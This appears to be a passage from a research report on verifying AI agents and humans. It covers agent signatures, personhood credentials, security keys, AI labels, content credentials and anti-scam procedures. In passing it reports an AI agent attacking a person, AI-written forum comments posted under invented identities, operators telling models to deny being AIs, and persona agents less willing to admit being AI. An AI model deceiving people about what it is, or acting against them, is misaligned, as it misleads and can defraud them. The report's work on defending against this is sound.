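If the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had signed its requests, the website could have linked them to the same provider, but the signature would not have named the person who gave the agent its instructions, which is what Shambaugh needed to know. A separate proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let providers publish a card for each agent that lists its identity, purpose and keys, among other things. The card would make the provider's claims easier to find, but a signature would not show that they were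 true.

When the AI Agent Index appeared, only one of the 30 agents it covered, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, digitally signed its requests. Seven published stable names and internet addresses that websites could check.

A signature also goes to the website rather than its users, though a forum could use it to label an agent's posts. The draft covers only web traffic, so it would not help someone who answers the telephone.

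### Proving that somebody is human

Another approach is to identify the humans. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without necessarily revealing which person. An issuer checks each applicant, for instance by looking at an identity document or scanning part of the body, and gives each person only one credential. The holder can use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing the credential itself. A well-designed system gives each website a different code for the same person, so that websites can't combine their records to track them.

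A forum that allows only one account per credential can limit fake accounts even if it doesn't stop them. Somebody who wants 1,000 accounts needs 1,000 people to supply credentials. The AI-written comments on r/changemyview came from several accounts with invented histories, and such a rule would have made those accounts harder to create.

But the credential shows only that a human obtained it, not whether an agent is writing at a given moment. Its holder can log in and let an agent write everything, or sell the credential to somebody who will. Issuers could make lending the credential riskier by tying it to a device or asking for a fresh face scan, but a person can pass the scan and then let an agent take over.

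The privacy risk depends on the design. An issuer that checks passports or eyes holds sensitive data, even if the websites never see it. World, the best-known project, scans people's irises. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in the country in March 2024. Credentials could also shut out people without documents or a suitable phone, and those who need to stay anonymous may not trust an issuer's promises.

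### A check that doesn't depend on judgement

Phishing-resistant login shows how much a technical check can achieve when it replaces a human decision. People have to notice that a website is fake before they type an ordinary password, but they don't have to when they use a security key (a small physical device) or a passkey stored on a phone.

When somebody registers with their bank, the device creates a pair of keys for the bank's web address. The bank keeps the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in the user's protected account. At each login, the bank sends a random number for the device to sign. If the person is on a fake site with a slightly different address, the browser finds no key for that address, so the device can't sign. Scammers can't talk people into revealing the private key, because people never see it.

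Google said in 2018 that it had had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. In 2019, its researchers reported that codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks, in which attackers could trick people into passing on the code. None of the users who relied only on security keys fell victim to a targeted attack.

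Users who choose security keys may be more careful than others, and Google had no comparison group of employees without them. But given how the keys work, they probably caused most of the difference. In the hospital trial, training lowered the click rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The two figures measure different things, since an employee with a security key may still click on a bad link, but the click no longer gives away the account.

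The protection covers only the login, so an agent can still persuade people to send money from their own accounts or read out private information. The same principle could help with some phone calls, however. A bank's app could show whether the bank is calling the customer at that moment, so the customer wouldn't have to judge the voice.

### What "unverified" would have to mean

Companies with a reputation to protect have good reasons to disclose their agents, sign their requests and mark their output, partly because websites may block agents they can't identify and regulators can fine companies that hide theirs. Dishonest operators would lose their advantage by doing the same, so they will use models without watermarks, instruct them to deny being AIs and leave their requests unsigned. A check that only honest operators use can expose a dishonest one only by making the lack of verification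 suspicious.

How suspicious it should be depends on how many honest callers use the check. In an invented example, 1,000 callers say they are from a bank, and ten of them are frauds. Suppose that no fraud can pass the check. If f is the share of callers who are frauds and v is the share of honest callers who are verified, then:

share of unverified callers who are frauds = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − v)]

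| Honest callers who are verified | Unverified honest callers | Unverified frauds | Chance that an unverified caller is a fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 495 | 10 | 2% |
| 90% | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Even when nine in ten honest callers are verified, most unverified callers are still honest. A lack of verification is strong evidence of dishonesty only when nearly all honest callers are verified, which voluntary adoption may never achieve. A law that requires verification can help by covering companies that wouldn't adopt it voluntarily.

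A single organisation can reach 100% coverage much sooner. If a bank verifies every call it makes, a customer can treat any unverified call in its name as fake, whatever other banks do. Likewise, if a bank accepts only phishing-resistant login, a fake site always fails the check.

Strangers on a forum are at the other extreme. Many honest people will never get a credential, so treating everyone unverified as an AI would mostly punish humans. Websites have a similar problem. They can ask an obvious bot for a signature, as the IETF draft allows, but human visitors don't sign their requests, so an agent that browses like a human can leave its requests unsigned without standing out. Websites will therefore learn little from a missing signature unless they also make humans prove that they are human, which would reduce people's privacy.

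## What do people still need to learn for those checks to work?

People need to learn what a check does and doesn't prove, and what to do when there is no check. Experience with web browsers suggests that the meaning of a security sign is hard to teach. Simple habits, such as hanging up and ringing back on a known number, look easier to teach, but they are supported more by reasoning than by trials.

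### The padlock and the company name

For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between the browser and the site so that outsiders can't read or change it. Many people took the padlock as a sign that the site itself was honest. Google redesigned the icon in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but in the company's 2021 research only 11% of participants knew precisely what it meant, according to a statement quoted in Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023).

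The padlock also became less informative as more sites displayed it. According to TechSpot, 14% of the million most popular sites used HTTPS in 2013, and by 2023 more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows did. By then, nearly all phishing sites used it too. Google announced in Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would retire the padlock, and replaced it that autumn with a neutral settings symbol.

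Browsers came closer to showing whom a site acted for when they displayed a company's name beside the address. The name appeared if the site had bought a certificate for which the issuer had checked the company's legal identity. In *The Web’s Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) removed the name for some Chrome users in a field experiment far larger than any before it, and most measures of people's behaviour didn't change. They also tested different ways of displaying names and addresses in surveys, but none significantly improved people's understanding of whose login page they were on. Later that year, Chrome and Firefox moved the names into a panel that people have to open.

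People are even less likely to notice when a sign is missing, according to a University of Washington (2019) lecture based on a 2007 study, *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*. So even if every honest company verified its calls, customers would still have to notice when a call lacked the verification mark.

### What people take an AI label to mean

An "AI-generated" label describes how an item was made, but people also treat it as a clue to whether the item is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans social media posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images. Only some participants saw labels.

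| Post | Effect of labels on people's judgement |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | More people rejected it |
| True claim, AI-made image | Fewer people believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | More people believed it |
| True claim, human-made image | No clear change |

People rejected a false claim beside an AI-made image 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none. Their d' was 0.41, compared with 0.47, and both scores are low.

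The Debrief reports the opposite error in an experiment with more than 400 people, where an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. The two results differ on what the label suggests to people, but in neither did it help them judge what was true.

One reason people distrust AI-labeled content is that they imagine more automation than there was. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports Altay and Gilardi's finding that readers doubted headlines with an AI label because they assumed an AI had done all the work. Some explanation may help. In a British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a label lowered a text's perceived accuracy less when researchers first drew people's attention to the use of AI in writing.

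### When only some items carry a label

Labelling some AI-made items can make the rest look more genuine. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six images carried a label. The "AI-generated" label lowered people's belief that the event shown had happened by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in the unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

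*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same pattern in two experiments with 11,044 people. The labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true.

Whether partial labelling does more good than harm depends on how many AI-made items get a label. If s is the share that do, the German figures give:

average change in belief in AI-made images = −0.091s + 0.019(1 − s)

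This is zero at s = 0.17, so labelling helps on average once about one in six AI-made images has a label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive topics. At that rate, average belief would fall by about 0.017.

That is a small benefit, and the formula probably overstates it. It assumes that a missing label is equally reassuring however common labels are, but people have more reason to trust an unlabelled image when most fakes carry a label. It also treats all fakes alike, although the people most eager to deceive are the most likely to remove the marks that platforms look for. On the other hand, the increase in belief was clear only for genuine photographs, where it is helpful. For unlabelled AI-made images, the increase was 0.011 and could be due to chance.

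Telling people that labelling is incomplete may not stop them from trusting what is unlabelled. In research on fact-checking warnings, unmarked stories gained credibility even after researchers had explained which stories got a warning, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Similarly, people who learn that companies' AI agents must announce themselves may conclude that a caller who announces nothing is human. No experiment seems to have tested this.

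### Do people notice and understand content credentials?

Content credentials are signed records of where a file came from, and people respond to them mostly when they can see the details. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway. The table gives the gains over previews without credentials, on seven-point scales.

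| What people saw | Trust in the news outlet | How clear the image's origin seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.37 |
| Logo, source, date and place | +0.29 | +1.51 |
| Full details, including verification and edits | +0.50 | +2.01 |

These gains show that people believed the credentials, but not that they could use them well. All the images were real, so nobody had to spot a misleading one. The researchers also made up some details where the originals weren't public, and participants had no way to check them. A dishonest publisher might gain trust in the same way. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns that promoters have sometimes overstated what credentials deliver, which could lead the public to trust them too much.

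Outside an experiment, people also have to find the details. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) compares how platforms displayed the same AI-made image. LinkedIn added an icon automatically, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube showed a label after the person posting it opted in. On all of them, viewers had to tap for more information.

Many people don't remember where a picture came from. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI-made image. Many who saw the real photograph later believed it was synthetic. People who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less favourable to the outlet, even when they were wrong. Labels did little to correct their mistakes.

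Longer disclosures are also easier to forget. In the persuasion experiment with the policy chatbot, nearly everyone remembered the short AI label, but only 79% of those who saw the chatbot's instructions remembered that disclosure.

### Teaching a procedure instead of detection

With a procedure, people know what to do whenever they get an unexpected call or message requesting something. They don't have to decide whether it comes from an AI, so a more convincing voice doesn't defeat the procedure.

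| Procedure | What it checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hang up and ring a number from a bank card or official website | Whether the organisation made the call | The person rings a number that the caller supplied |
| Ask for a phrase the family has agreed | Whether the caller knows the family's secret | The relative has forgotten it, or somebody has given it away |
| Refuse to pay or share codes on any incoming contact | Nothing, because it applies to every caller | The caller invents an emergency that seems to justify an exception |
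| Ask whom an agent acts for | Only what the agent has been told to answer | The agent gives a false name |

A small change to a checking procedure can make it useless. Charlotte Cowles, an American journalist who writes about money, described in 2024 how a man posing as a federal agent, when asked for proof, told Cowles to look up the Federal Trade Commission's main number and wait for him to call from it. The right number appeared on the screen because scammers can fake caller ID, and Cowles later handed over $50,000. If Cowles had called that number instead, the call would have reached the real commission. Lessons therefore have to stress that people should place the call themselves, as well as which number to use.

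ConsumerAffairs (2026) recommends keeping a written script beside the phone, with lines such as "I never make financial decisions during unexpected phone calls." It argues that scammers try to keep people talking, and that with a script people don't have to think of a reply under pressure. Retirement Living gives similar advice and adds that scripts may make older people more confident. Both rely on reasoning and cite no trial.

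The most closely related trials suggest that advice alone may not be enough. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, people who had seen fake messages in training were better at recognising Social Security scams days later. People who only read advice, including Social Security's own materials, were not. That trial used emails and tested recognition, so it doesn't show whether people would hang up on a caller.

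Two older experiments used telephone calls. Bullee and colleagues ran an awareness campaign on phone scams, then rang people with a simulated scam, and found that the campaign protected them for only about a week. Harris and colleagues found that a warning given three months before the call made no difference. People might remember a procedure for longer than a general warning, since there is less to remember, but this would need a trial. Researchers could teach a random half of a group to hang up and ring back, wait a month, and then ring everyone with a harmless false request.

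The FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase. This makes sense because a scammer who clones a relative's voice from a recording won't learn the phrase from it. No trial seems to have tested this advice either. Scammers have talked people into sharing login codes, so they could probably get the phrase the same way. A frightened parent may also not think to ask for it.

Asking whom an agent acts for is useful mainly because the person can then call the company it names and ask whether the agent is theirs. If an agent denies being an AI or evades the question, that isn't proof of fraud. Gausen and colleagues point out that a company that gives its agent a role, such as a customer-service persona, may unknowingly make it less likely to admit to being an AI.

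### What current programmes teach

Most public programmes teach people to use AI sensibly or to avoid fraud in general. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that develop or use AI systems to make sure their staff know enough about AI for their work. This helps employees who run an AI sales agent more than the customers it calls.

Schools are beginning to teach students to recognise AI. The European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in 2025. The skills it lists include recognising AI's role and influence in different settings. In 2029 the OECD's PISA study, which compares 15-year-olds across countries, will include a test of media and AI literacy. The test could show which countries' students judge digital sources well, but it won't cover adults and can't show which lessons caused the differences.

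Bank and police campaigns come closer to teaching a procedure. Britain's Take Five campaign urges people to stop before handing over money or information, and to contact their bank if they think they have fallen for a scam. Customers of most large British banks can dial 159 to reach their bank safely without searching for its number.

In the United States, Verizon sponsors free workshops for older adults that include identifying AI. None of these programmes seems to have published a test of whether people are better afterwards at recognising AI agents or handling their calls safely. Fraud prevention programmes in general are rarely evaluated. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare*, a research review, describes research on which educational programmes work as "just emerging".

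### Older adults and people with little digital experience

Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026) reports research showing that fraud victims are often younger and better educated than most people assume. But older victims tend to lose more. *Spot the Scam* (2026) cites a median loss of $1,000 among Americans aged 70 or over, compared with $550 among young adults.

Knowing about scams seems to help older people avoid them, though the evidence is weaker than headlines suggest. *Scam awareness found to be best defense for older adults* (Jackson, 2023) describes an experiment that staged a government impostor scam on 644 people in Chicago, whose average age was 85.6. More than 16% fell for it, according to HealthDay's *Experiment Shows Many Seniors Falling Prey to 'Impostor Scams'* (2023), and those who knew more about scammers' tactics did better.

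However, the researchers had not taught anybody those tactics, so people with sharper minds may have resisted better because they already knew more. Boyle and colleagues had earlier found that, among 935 older people, those with low scam awareness were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease in the following years. So for some people, poor awareness may be an early symptom that a lesson can't fix.

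Experiments on AI labels provide little evidence about older people. In the German study, belief in AI-made images rose by 0.002 for each year of age, after allowing for internet skills. Over 40 years that would add up to 0.08, almost as much as a label reduces belief. But only four of the 877 participants were 65 or older. Trattner and colleagues studied a much better spread of ages and found that credentials affected older and younger people about equally.

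Technical checks can also leave out people without the right device. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) cite surveys in which only 61% of older Americans owned a smartphone, so a bank app that confirms a call would not help many of the others. People can call the number on the back of a bank card from any telephone, so that is the better check to teach this group.

Someone else can do the checking for people who can no longer follow a procedure. SecurityBrief describes a phone that shows photographs of up to six trusted contacts and lets a caregiver block calls from unknown numbers. Blocking those calls stops unfamiliar AI agents without anyone having to recognise them, but it also stops a genuine call from a hospital whose number the caregiver forgot to add.
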